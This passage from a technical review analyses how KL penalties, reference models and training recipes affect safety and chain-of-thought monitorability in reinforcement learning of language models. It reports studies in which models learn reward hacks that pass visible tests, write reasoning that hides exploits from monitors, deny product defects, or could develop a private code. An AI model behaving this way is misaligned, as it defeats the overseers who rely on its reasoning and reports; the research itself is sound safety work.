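with both quantities computed under the base model. This is Monteiro Paes and colleagues' covariance formula for the gain in reward, with safety in place of the reward. If correctness and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and the safety rate stays exactly the same.

Cho and colleagues prove, without assuming independence, that the change is at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence. A rate cannot change by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 1. Raising a success rate from p to 100% requires a chi-squared divergence of at least (1 − p)/p. If training achieves full success, the bound is therefore informative only for prompts that the base model already solves more than half the time.

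The theorem also treats each prompt separately, so it cannot address developers' fear that training on mathematics will alter the model's response to a request for help with a crime, because one network handles both. When each prompt is considered separately, there is little safety to lose on a mathematics problem, since nearly every output is harmless. On the criminal request, the verifier has no correct answer to reward, so the exact optimum leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

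Cho and colleagues tested six Qwen2.5 models trained with verifiers on mathematics or code, and two trained by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples. They gave each model, and the model it was trained from, 1,418 requests from five safety benchmarks covering hate speech, physical danger and other harms. A classifier marked each response as harmful or not. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after training with verifiers and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning.

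The next table breaks these averages down by model. It combines the published rates for the five benchmarks, weighted by their numbers of requests.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful before (%) | Harmful after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifier, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifier, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verifier, mathematics | 26.0 | 28.6 |
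| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifier, code | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifier, mathematics | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Verifier, mathematics | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.8 | 44.1 |

The average improvement comes entirely from the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful responses to most requests before training. The other four became slightly more harmful, by 2.4 points on average. The rise is clearest for the 32B model, which was the safest before training. On BeaverTails, the largest benchmark, with 1,000 requests, the share of its responses that were harmful rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, too large a rise to attribute to chance. Training with verifiers did far less damage than supervised fine-tuning, but the claim that it leaves safety guardrails intact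 is too strong for models that started with good guardrails.

### The penalty or the harmless tasks

The KL penalty probably explains little of this result. In their own runs, Cho and colleagues used weights of 0.0001 for the 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model, which are so small that they barely change the exact optimum. They report no run without a penalty.

The harmlessness of the tasks is a more likely explanation, because nothing in a mathematics or coding exercise rewards a model for helping with a crime. The models also learned from their own outputs, which Shenfeld and colleagues found keeps divergence low without any penalty. In addition, the researchers stopped training early. The supervised models learned from reasoning that other models had written. Since the two groups differed in their data as well as their training method, the comparison can't separate these causes.

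Two further experiments would help. One would repeat the same training with β set to zero. The other would use a task that rewards harmful behaviour, such as a coding task that an agent can pass by deleting the tests. Correctness and safety would then be negatively correlated, and Cho and colleagues' formula predicts that safety would fall.

### Average limits and individual prompts

Most of the models got worse even though the average improved by 3.2 points. Limiting the average loss of safety can likewise allow large losses on some prompts. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) measures the loss on a prompt by how far the log-probability of a known safe reply has fallen relative to the reference model. Suppose developers require the average fall to stay below 0.1 nats. If the fall were 1.1 nats on 9% of the prompts and zero on the rest, the average would be 0.099. The model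 would satisfy the limit, even though the safe reply would be only a third as probable as before on those 9%. The failures could be worse still if safe replies became more probable on other prompts, since those gains would offset larger falls.

An average KL budget has the same weakness. An average of 0.05 nats per prompt allows 5 nats on one prompt in a hundred, which is enough to raise the probability of an action on that prompt from one in a million under the base model to about 41%.

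Entesari and Fazlyab limit the number of failures directly. In their main experiments, at most 5% of a set of safety examples may show a fall of more than 0.1 nats. Before each training step, the method checks whether the step would push the model towards breaking this limit. If so, it removes just enough of the part of the step that would do this. Like SignCert-PO, the method restricts the direction of movement more than the distance.

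They tested it only on supervised fine-tuning, not on reinforcement learning. They first trained three chat models on safe replies, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary task examples and half harmful requests with harmful answers. They measured harmful responses on 700 separate requests. The table shows the results for the runs on GSM8K arithmetic, as percentages.

| Model | Harmful, before fine-tuning | Harmful, plain fine-tuning | Harmful, with the limit | Accuracy, before fine-tuning | Accuracy, plain fine-tuning | Accuracy, with the limit |
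|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0 | 63.7 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6 | 68.1 | 54.8 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6 | 89.4 | 79.4 | 17.5 | 35.5 | 26.8 |

The limit prevented nearly all of the increase in harmful responses. On the 4B model it also prevented most of the gain in arithmetic, but on two easier classification tasks it lowered accuracy by less than two points for sentiment and not at all for news topics. As the share of harmful examples in the sentiment task rose from 5% to 50%, the rate of harmful responses stayed between 31% and 34% with the limit but rose from 43% to 55% with plain fine-tuning.

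These results do not show that counting failures beats limiting an average. A count changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot optimize it directly. The researchers replace it with a ramp, max(0, 1 + 10(x − 0.1)), where x is the fall in log-probability. This equals 10x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Keeping the ramp's average below 0.05 is therefore the same as keeping the average fall below 0.005 nats, with improvements counted as zero so that they cannot offset falls elsewhere. This does ensure that no more than 5% of the safety examples exceed 0.1 nats, but it does so through a very tight limit on an average.

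The protection also did not fully extend to the worst cases on new requests. For the 9B model, the 90th percentile of the classifier's harm probability rose from 0.78 before fine-tuning to 0.86 after the arithmetic run. SafeLoRA, which edits the weights after training, kept it at 0.76 but had lower accuracy.

The choice of reference model also mattered. By the researchers' measure, the initial training on safe replies had made two of the three models more harmful. The original Llama model responded harmfully to 55% of the requests, and the version used as the reference did so for 79%. The limit then kept the model at this worse level, because it only prevents deterioration from the reference.

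## Limiting the answers or limiting the reasoning

The limits discussed so far apply to a model's whole output. Developers can instead limit only the chain of thought, only the answer, or the link between them. The choice matters because people and automated monitors read the chain of thought to find out what a model is about to do. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than checking only actions and answers.

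Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why monitoring a model's reasoning can work. On hard tasks, a model has to write down intermediate steps because it cannot do enough of the reasoning internally. On easier tasks, models still tend to think out loud, though Korbak and colleagues warn that training can weaken this tendency even when the reward ignores the chain of thought. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model already reveals less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

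### How the divergence splits

Write z for the reasoning and a for the answer. The policy produces the pair with probability π(z) × π(a | z), where π(a | z) is the probability of the answer given the reasoning. The divergence therefore splits into a sum of two parts, just as it does over tokens. This is the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(whole output) = KL(reasoning) + average KL(answer given reasoning)

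The average is over the reasoning that the policy writes. The divergence also splits the other way:

KL(whole output) = KL(answers overall) + average KL(reasoning given answer)

"Answers overall" means how often each answer appears, whatever reasoning came before it. None of the four terms can be negative, so limiting the whole output also limits each one. Limiting only one term may leave the others unlimited.

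Suppose that on a coding prompt the base model plans a general program half the time and a shortcut half the time, and follows its plan 90% of the time. So overall, it writes each kind of program half the time. The table shows the divergence of three other policies from this base model, in nats.

| Policy | Reasoning | Answer given reasoning | Answers overall | Whole output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
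| Same plans, but either program is equally likely after either plan | 0 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Same plans, but the program contradicts the plan 90% of the time | 0 | 1.76 | 0 | 1.76 |
| Always plans a general program and follows the plan 90% of the time | 0.69 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

The first two policies write each kind of program exactly as often as the base model, so a limit on the overall answers permits both, even at a budget of zero. But a reader would learn nothing about the first policy's programs from its plans, and would usually be misled by the second's. A limit on the answer given the reasoning restricts both policies. It permits the third, whose plans correspond to its programs as they did in the base model, although it now writes mostly general programs.

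### What each limit costs in reward

When the verifier checks only the answer, limiting how far the overall distribution of answers moves from the base model reduces reward exactly as much as placing the same limit on the whole output. The coin-flip bound applies even to the answers alone, and the tilted distribution meets it in both cases. Full success therefore requires moving at least ln(1/p) nats either way, where p is the base model's success rate.

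A limit on how far the answer given the reasoning can diverge from the base model may lower the achievable reward very little, however small p is. If there is some line of reasoning after which the base model nearly always answers correctly, a policy can write that reasoning every time and then answer exactly as the base model would. The policy then diverges from the base model only in its reasoning, which this limit doesn't restrict.

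The same freedom applies to harmful behaviour. Suppose the base model plans a harmful act in one of every million outputs and then carries it out. A policy could write that plan every time and still have zero divergence in the answer given the reasoning. Limiting this divergence can help keep the reasoning informative, but it doesn't limit how often the model misbehaves.

### Training the reasoning to predict the answer

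*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate training stage meant to make a model's reasoning more useful to monitors. The stage rewards reasoning that makes the model's own answer easier to predict, and limits how far training can change the answer the model gives for a given piece of reasoning. It uses neither monitors' verdicts nor labels for bad behaviour.

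The quantity they want to increase is the mutual information between reasoning and answer, which is how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer once the prompt is known. They estimate it with a method from *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026). For each prompt, the model writes n outputs, and every answer is then scored under all n pieces of reasoning. Output i earns

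(1 / length of aᵢ) × { ln π(aᵢ | zᵢ) − ln [ (1/n) Σₖ π(aᵢ | zₖ) ] }

Suppose there are eight outputs, and an answer has a probability of 50% after its own reasoning but 1% after the reasoning in each of the other seven. The average is about 7.1%, so the term in braces is ln(0.5/0.071), or 1.95 nats. The term cannot exceed ln 8, or 2.08, because the probability after the answer's own reasoning has a weight of one eighth in the average. If the model would give the same answer whatever reasoning it had written, the score is zero.

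Anwar and colleagues focus on the least informative reasoning. They cap the scores within each group at the 75th percentile, so the model gains nothing by making its most informative reasoning even more informative.

Mutual information alone does not measure whether words keep their ordinary meaning. In the coding example, it is 0.37 nats both for the base model and for the policy whose programs contradict its plans, because a reader who knew about the reversal could predict the programs equally well. A model could therefore earn the reward by developing a private code. A limit on the overall answers would not prevent this, and it would be hard to compute because it requires summing over all possible reasoning. The answer given the reasoning is much easier to check, because the developer needs only the probability each model assigns to the sampled answer.

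The full objective is to maximise the information score while keeping the chi-squared divergence of the answer given the reasoning below a limit ε. Chi-squared penalises large increases in probability more heavily than KL does. A controller adjusts the weight on the divergence, much as Ziegler and colleagues did with their KL penalty. The information reward changes only how the model writes its reasoning tokens, and the divergence penalty changes only how it writes its answer tokens, although both act on the same network.

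Reasoning can become more informative in two ways, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation and replacement. In revelation, the model behaves as before but states what it is doing. In replacement, it switches to different reasoning that leads to different behaviour. In an appendix, they use a toy model with two kinds of reasoning and two kinds of answer to compare how the two kinds of limit affect revelation and replacement. A limit on the overall answers holds the rate of misbehaviour roughly constant, so it allows revelation but restricts replacement. A limit on the answer given the reasoning allows both, as long as the model can already produce the reasoning each one needs. They did not train a model under a limit on the overall answers.

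### Recovering what shorter reasoning lost

Developers often train models to reason briefly because long reasoning is expensive, but brief reasoning can leave out steps that a monitor needs. Anwar and colleagues reproduced this problem in GPT-OSS-120B by rewarding short, correct answers to science questions for 200 training steps. On GPQA-Diamond, its median reasoning length fell from 881 tokens to 261. A language model graded the reasoning from 0 to 4 on how complete and readable it was, and the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

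They then applied their method to the shortened model, using it as the reference model. With a budget of 1, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost score and kept 80.2% of the token savings. The median length rose to 384 tokens and the score to 3.66. The table shows the results for different budgets and lengths of earlier training. Each cell gives the percentage of the lost score recovered, then the percentage of token savings kept.

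| Test | Steps of shortening | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 100 | 58.9 / 76.8 | 74.6 / 37.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 200 | 39.4 / 85.0 | 56.3 / 80.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 100 | 54.3 / 65.7 | 78.9 / 35.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 200 | 39.5 / 87.0 | 42.4 / 82.2 |
| AIME | 100 | 11.5 / 61.3 | 54.4 / 21.1 |
| AIME | 200 | 29.3 / 83.5 | 23.6 / 72.5 |

A larger budget usually recovered more of the score and always lost more of the savings. In the last row, however, the larger budget recovered less of the score. The AIME test has only 60 problems and each setting had two training runs, so this could be noise.

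Recovery at a budget of 1 did not lower accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell from 50.4% to 44.3% during the shortening, then rose to 46.6% after recovery. When the researchers removed the limit, accuracy dropped to 27.4%, the reasoning grew to nearly four times the length, and the reasoning's score fell too.

However, Anwar and colleagues also trained the shortened model with a much simpler reward, a bonus for every reasoning token, and its reasoning scored slightly higher on GPQA-Diamond (3.70, against 3.66 for their method). The simpler reward also scored higher on the other two tests, but it used more tokens on all three. Much of the recovery may therefore come from longer reasoning, with the information reward mainly reducing the tokens it takes.

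### Correct programs with and without the limit

A second experiment separates the effect of the method from the effect of length alone. The researchers began with a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, under pressure from a monitor. This model usually wrote hacks, programs that passed the tests shown in the prompt but failed hidden ones, and its reasoning seldom revealed this. They then trained it further for information, with several budgets and with no limit. The table gives average percentages over three to five runs per setting.

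| Training | Correct programs | Hacks | Hacks the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.2 | 86.3 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Budget 0.2 | 38.2 | 43.9 | 26.6 | 4.3 |
| Budget 0.4 | 48.6 | 26.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |
| Budget 0.5 | 30.4 | 20.5 | 40.5 | 14.9 |
| Budget 1 | 38.5 | 32.8 | 54.5 | 11.8 |
| No limit | 20.7 | 10.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |

Without the limit, 20.7% of programs were correct, compared with 48.6% at a budget of 0.4 and 11.2% for the starting model. Hacks became rarer mainly because about 69% of the programs failed even the visible tests. The monitor caught more of the remaining hacks but also raised five times as many false alarms. The unlimited runs varied widely, with a standard error of 12 points on the share of correct programs, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

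Longer reasoning accounts for little of the improvement here. A model that earned a bonus for longer reasoning wrote about as much as the one with a budget of 0.4, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its hacks. The cap on high scores also mattered. Without it, 34.0% of programs were correct with the same budget, and two of the four runs deteriorated.

To find out where the change had happened, Anwar and colleagues gave one model's reasoning to the other and let it write the program. Given reasoning from the models trained with a budget of 0.4, the starting model wrote correct programs 47.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the trained models themselves and 12.0% when it used its own reasoning. The trained models had therefore learned to write better reasoning, but the way they turned reasoning into programs had barely changed. This change is replacement, which the limit was meant to allow.

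The same test makes it harder to explain why the limit helped. Given reasoning from the unlimited runs, the starting model wrote correct programs only 25.9% of the time, and the unlimited models did so 22.4% of the time. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the reasoning, which the limit does not directly restrict. A stable link may give the reasoning a better target, since the reward depends on how well the model itself predicts its answers. Alternatively, the limit may have just held training back, because the controller lowers the weight on the information reward whenever the divergence exceeds the budget.

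A limit measured from a badly behaved reference model can also hold back improvement, as in Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments. In a third experiment, GPT-OSS-120B had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects to customers. With a budget of 1, its rate of denial fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the share of denials that the monitor detected rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. Without the limit, the denials stopped.

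Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains survive further training or a model that actively tries to hide its reasoning.

### When a KL penalty makes the reasoning less faithful

An ordinary KL penalty applies to every token, including the reasoning. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), noticed a possible side effect in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained Olmo 32B, an open model, on programming problems whose tests had three known weaknesses. They described the weaknesses in the prompt and asked the model not to exploit them, but the problems were so hard that exploiting the weaknesses was the easiest way to earn reward.

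The model learned to exploit the tests both without a penalty and with a penalty of weight 0.02. With the penalty, its reasoning was more often what the researchers call unfaithful, meaning that it didn't match what the model did.

*Preliminary investigation*, a follow-up UK AISI published in June 2026, repeated the comparison with three random seeds for Olmo. The penalty made the reasoning less faithful each time. With one seed for Qwen-2.5-32B, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. A language model judged whether the reasoning matched the behaviour.

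The proposed explanation is that the reward depends only on the program, while the penalty also affects the reasoning. If the model can exploit the tests without first reasoning about it, describing the exploit earns no extra reward, and the penalty pulls the reasoning back towards the base model's usual attempts at an honest solution. In terms of the chain rule, the policy diverges little in its reasoning and mostly in the answer given the reasoning.

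The exact optimum under a penalty would behave somewhat differently. Because the reward depends only on the answer, the optimum keeps the base model's distribution of reasoning for each answer. If the base model's reasoning mentions the exploit in 80% of the rare outputs that use one, that share stays at 80%. The finding could therefore arise because the base model's reasoning seldom mentions the exploits it uses, in which case the penalty preserves an existing fault, or because training falls short of the optimum. Measuring how often the base model's reasoning mentions these exploits would help separate the two explanations.

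UK AISI tested its explanation by applying the penalty only to the program. By the chain rule, this penalises the answer given the reasoning, which is the same part of the output that Anwar and colleagues limit. The rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by roughly half. That supports the explanation, but the change also put fewer tokens under penalty, so a weaker penalty on the whole output might have had some of the same effect. Adding a small penalty for unfaithful reasoning made the reasoning almost fully faithful. The researchers are unsure whether penalising unfaithful reasoning is safe, because a model might learn to satisfy the judge without becoming more honest.

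Models that exploited the tests and said so in their reasoning misbehaved about three times as often on unrelated safety tests as models whose reasoning was unfaithful. A penalty could therefore make exploiting the tests harder to detect while limiting the spread of misbehaviour to other tasks.

The evidence covers only a few runs on two models. The same three simple exploits worked on every problem, so a model could memorise them. Exploits that require real planning might instead force it to reason openly. The leading developers have also not disclosed whether they use a KL penalty on their models' reasoning.

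Many developers try to protect the chain of thought from training pressure. OpenAI aims not to grade it during reinforcement learning, and has disclosed cases where it was graded by accident. UK AISI argues that a KL penalty also puts pressure on the reasoning, so a developer who claims to apply no such pressure should disclose whether its training includes a KL penalty.

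## Published training recipes: dropping the penalty and moving the reference

Companies that release their models' weights often publish their training settings, so outsiders can see whether they use a KL penalty. Most of the recent recipes for reasoning models use a very weak penalty or none. Many still limit how far the model moves, but measure that movement from a recent copy of the model instead of the base model. Small movements from one copy to the next can add up to a large movement from the base model.

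### From a small penalty to none

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1 with a penalty weight of 0.001, but used other methods to deal with the main side effects of training. To stop R1 from mixing languages, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the right language. This reward slightly lowered performance. The second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps and used preference-based reward models only in the last 400, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that a stronger penalty would have had much the same effect as this 400-step limit.

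Other developers dropped the penalty in 2025. DAPO removed it to improve performance, as Liu, Liu and colleagues note in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025). Its developers argued that a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point anyway. Open-Reasoner-Zero, another open recipe, also had no KL penalty, so its developers had one less difficult setting to tune.

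DeepSeek's later models fit the same trend. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can give better results in mathematics. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained a specialist model for each domain, using GRPO with settings close to its earlier ones, then distilled more than ten specialists into one model. The distillation minimises a weighted sum of the merged model's reverse KL divergences from the specialists, measured on outputs the merged model generates. This KL term pulls the merged model towards the specialists rather than the base model. If the distillation worked perfectly, the merged model would match the relevant specialist in each domain and be as far from the base model as that specialist is.

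Lambert describes several other recipes from 2026. The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and the Kimi K3 recipe has neither a penalty nor a reference model. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-developers found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set it to zero. Some open tools still have a penalty. In the training library open-instruct, for example, its weight is fixed at 0.05.

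These developers cite reward, speed and stability as their reasons. Their reports are good evidence that a strong reasoning model doesn't need a penalty, and some evidence that a penalty lowers scores in large training runs. They are not evidence that the penalty was useless for safety, because comparing mathematics scores with and without it doesn't measure refusals, the faithfulness of the reasoning or rare misbehaviour. The reports are also limited because developers change many settings at once and seldom publish failed runs. Outsiders can't tell whether the leading closed developers follow the same trend, because those developers don't disclose their practice.

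### Limits on each update

Reinforcement learning usually alternates between sampling a large batch of outputs and updating the model several times on that batch. In DeepSeek-R1's training, each batch had 8,192 outputs and was used for 16 updates. By the last update, the model has moved away from the sampling policy, the copy that generated the outputs, so the batch no longer reliably represents what the model would write. The gap is larger in asynchronous training, where some machines generate outputs while others update the model. It also grows when the generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities.

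PPO and GRPO use clipping to limit how far the current model moves from the policy that generated the samples. For each token, they divide its probability under the current model by its probability under the sampling policy. Once an update has pushed this ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, pushing it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. A typical ε is 0.2, but DeepSeek used 10 for the first stage of DeepSeek-R1, so clipping began only when a token had become 11 times as probable. DeepSeek had found that a low ε removed the learning signal for too many tokens and that a high one risked instability.

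Clipping doesn't limit the total change, because each new batch comes from a newer copy of the model. With ε = 0.2, a token whose probability rises by 20% on each of 26 successive batches ends up more than 100 times as probable as at the start. Even the limit for a single batch can be exceeded, because an update that starts inside the range can overshoot it.

Drift from the sampling policy has become a more pressing problem as developers train agents that take many turns to finish a task. Lambert writes that in TMax, instabilities were absent below five turns and increased beyond ten. Several recent methods therefore leave out the parts of a batch that have drifted too far. DPPO estimates the divergence between the sampling policy and the policy being trained at each token, and ignores the tokens where it is too large. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a similar rule that ignores whole outputs, but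 only those that scored below average. DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, but that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it.

A KL penalty can serve the same purpose if developers measure it from the sampling policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) does this with a weight of 0.04 for small models trained from scratch. Without the penalty, GRPO's error rose during training when the reward came only at the end of the output. Li and colleagues used the same weight in the experiments that lost about ten points of accuracy on MATH, but they measured the penalty from the base model, so it restrained the model differently.

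Penalising drift from a recent copy of the model can speed up learning. In *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) hold a reference model fixed for one round of updates, apply a KL penalty for drift from it, and then replace it with the current model. They don't penalise drift from the base model in any run. In one test, they refreshed the sampling policy only once every 64 updates. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 50% accuracy on its training problems after about 200 updates with their method and about 640 with clipped GRPO. Two methods without the KL penalty collapsed at that model size.

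On eight mathematics benchmarks, their method scored higher than GRPO in all seven comparisons that used outdated samples, by at most 2.6 percentage points. With fresh samples the two methods scored about the same, as we would expect if the benefit comes from controlling drift from the sampling policy.

### What replacing the reference does

DeepSeek replaced its reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so the penalty applied to the policy's movement within each of 26 stretches, measured from the start of that stretch.

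The formula for the tilted distribution shows what this does to the total. Suppose that training reaches the exact optimum in each round. After the first round, the policy π₁(y) is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). If π₁ then becomes the reference, the second round multiplies by the same factor again, so π₂(y) is proportional to π₀(y) exp(2r(y)/β). After K rounds,

π_K(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp( K r(y)/β )

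which is the optimum for a single round with a penalty weight of β/K. Ten rounds at a weight of 1 lead to the same policy as one round at 0.1.

In this example, the base model solves a prompt 1% of the time, β = 1, and the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Each round adds 1 to the log-odds of success. The table gives the success rate and the divergences, in nats, after selected rounds.

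| Round | Success rate | Divergence from the previous round's model | Divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.12 | 2.09 |
| 7 | 92% | 0.05 | 3.94 |
| 10 | 99.55% | 0.003 | 4.56 |

Ten rounds take the success rate from 1% to about 99.5%. No round moves the policy by more than about 0.12 nats, but the total divergence from the starting model is about 4.6 nats. A developer couldn't recover that total by adding up the ten separate divergences, which sum to only 0.49 nats. Each round's divergence is averaged over that round's outputs, most of which are still wrong in the early rounds. The total is averaged over the final model's outputs, nearly all of which are correct answers that gained probability in every round.

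Each replacement has the same effect as lowering β. With a verifier, this brings the policy closer to the filtered model, so the total here levels off at 4.6 nats. With a reward model, errors in the scores matter more.

### Reference replacement in real training

Real training moves more slowly than exact rounds would. In *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, Song and Zhu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B for eight rounds on two small tasks, replacing the reference after each round. In one task the model picked which of eight safety tests to run next, and in the other it moved between 12 steps of a physics solution. With so few options, they could estimate the model's whole distribution over choices from repeated samples.

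They set β to 0.375, so eight exact rounds would have ended at the optimum for a weight of 0.047. They found the weight that training had actually reached by comparing the change in reward between rounds with the sum of the forward and reverse KL, using the relation behind Monteiro Paes and colleagues' formula for the gain. The weight was 3.04 times the nominal one in the first task and 3.45 times in the second, so about three real rounds had the effect of one exact round. With this correction, the formula predicted the changes in the model's choices fairly well (correlations of 0.76 and 0.89).

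In *FABSVer*, Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether replacing the reference improves results. They trained Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and judge their own answers, with a KL weight of 0.01. With a fixed reference, both reward and divergence nearly stopped rising late in training. Replacing the reference every four passes over the data, three times in all, let the reward rise further. The table shows average scores in per cent on five mathematics benchmarks.

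| Model | Solving, fixed reference | Solving, replaced reference | Judging, fixed reference | Judging, replaced reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 25.6 | 26.6 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| 3B | 33.3 | 33.9 | 70.8 | 77.0 |
| 7B | 42.6 | 44.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. Pan and colleagues explain them with a theorem that the expected reward is at most the KL divergence plus a constant that depends on the reference. They argue that the reward must stop growing when the divergence does. However, their rewards never exceed 1, so the bound no longer limits them once the divergence reaches 1 nat. At a penalty weight of 0.01, the exact optimum would also earn nearly full reward on most prompts. The plateau is therefore more likely to come from how training behaves under a penalty than from a limit set by the fixed reference.

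The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of replacing the reference from that of a weaker penalty. Four stretches of training at a weight of 0.01, each reaching its exact optimum, are equivalent to one at 0.0025, so a run with a fixed reference at that weight would be a fairer test. Liu and colleagues credit the same technique in ProRL with recovering the performance lost to a fixed penalty while keeping long training runs stable.

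Replacing the reference doesn't make rare successes easier to find. For a simplified model, Bai and colleagues prove that repeated rounds bring the policy's success rate close to that of any comparison policy that is at most C times as likely as the base model to answer each prompt correctly. The number of samples needed is polynomial in C. If the comparison policy always solves a prompt that the base model solves once in a million attempts, C is at least a million.

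### A reference between the base model and the current one

Developers can also move the reference only part of the way. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, split the penalty into a share α on drift from the base model and a share 1 − α on drift from the current policy π_t. They prove that this is equivalent to a single penalty on drift from a blend of the two:

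π_ref(y) ∝ π₀(y)^α × π_t(y)^(1−α)

Unlike full replacement, this blend limits how far the policy can move from the base model in total. Suppose training has raised the log-odds of success above the base model's by c. The blend keeps a fraction 1 − α of c, and the next exact round adds 1/β, so c approaches 1/(αβ). In the 1% example with β = 1 and α = 0.1, c settles at 10. The success rate is then about 99.5%, the same as after ten full replacements, but further rounds no longer move the policy. A developer can therefore choose the size of each round and the final distance separately.

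He and colleagues tested the idea by training a model for helpfulness with PPO and a reward model, so their results may not carry over to reasoning. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's 81% of the time with ordinary PPO, 88% with the split penalty, and 90% with both the split penalty and clipping.

They attribute the improvement to high-reward outputs that the base model rarely produces and that the blended reference makes easier to reach. However, the exact optimum is still a tilted version of the base model, so the highest reward available at each divergence is unchanged. If the method earns more reward at the same divergence, it must be bringing training closer to that limit.

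### When the coded penalty differs from the intended one

Even a recipe that gives the weight and the reference leaves out something important, which is how the code computes the penalty. Write ℓ for the logarithm of a token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. Developers commonly estimate the divergence from sampled tokens in one of two ways:

K1 = ℓ

K3 = exp(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ

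Both estimators average to the reverse KL, but K3 usually varies less from sample to sample, so many developers prefer it. Either can still give the wrong gradient, as K3 did in Song, Zhang and colleagues' data-mixing experiments.

Changing the policy affects the divergence through both the log-ratio of each output and how often each output occurs. If developers put the divergence estimate in the loss and differentiate it on a fixed batch, they capture only the first effect, and if they subtract it from the reward, they capture only the second. For K1, the first effect averages to zero because probabilities sum to one. K1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while K1 in the loss adds noise without restraining the model.

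*A Comedy of Estimators* compares the four combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on MATH with fresh samples.

| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Reverse KL plus an error | Partial or full collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

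Putting K1 in the loss destabilised the Llama model at three of the four weights tested. It made the Qwen model collapse at every weight when the researchers made four updates per batch.

GRPO normally puts K3 in the loss. Training this way was stable, but the models scored lower than those trained with K1 in the reward. At a weight of 0.05, K1 in the reward raised the Qwen model's scores by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, relative to K3 in the loss. For the Llama model, the average gains were 16% and 4%. Some of the accuracy loss that developers attribute to the KL penalty may therefore come from putting K3 in the loss. This doesn't explain all of it, since higher weights lowered the scores under both versions.

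K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss also differ in which changes they restrain most. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of one in a million and the policy raises it to 50%. K1 pushes it back down with a strength of ℓ, or 13.1, and K3 with a strength of 1 − exp(−ℓ), or almost exactly 1. If the policy instead lowers a token from 50% to one in a thousand, K1 pushes it back up with a strength of 6.2 and K3 with a strength of 499. As Liu and colleagues point out, K3 in the loss is too weak when the policy raises an improbable token this far, and can become unstable when the policy lowers a probable one. The first case matters more for safety, because a rare harmful act becomes common only if the policy makes some improbable tokens much more likely.

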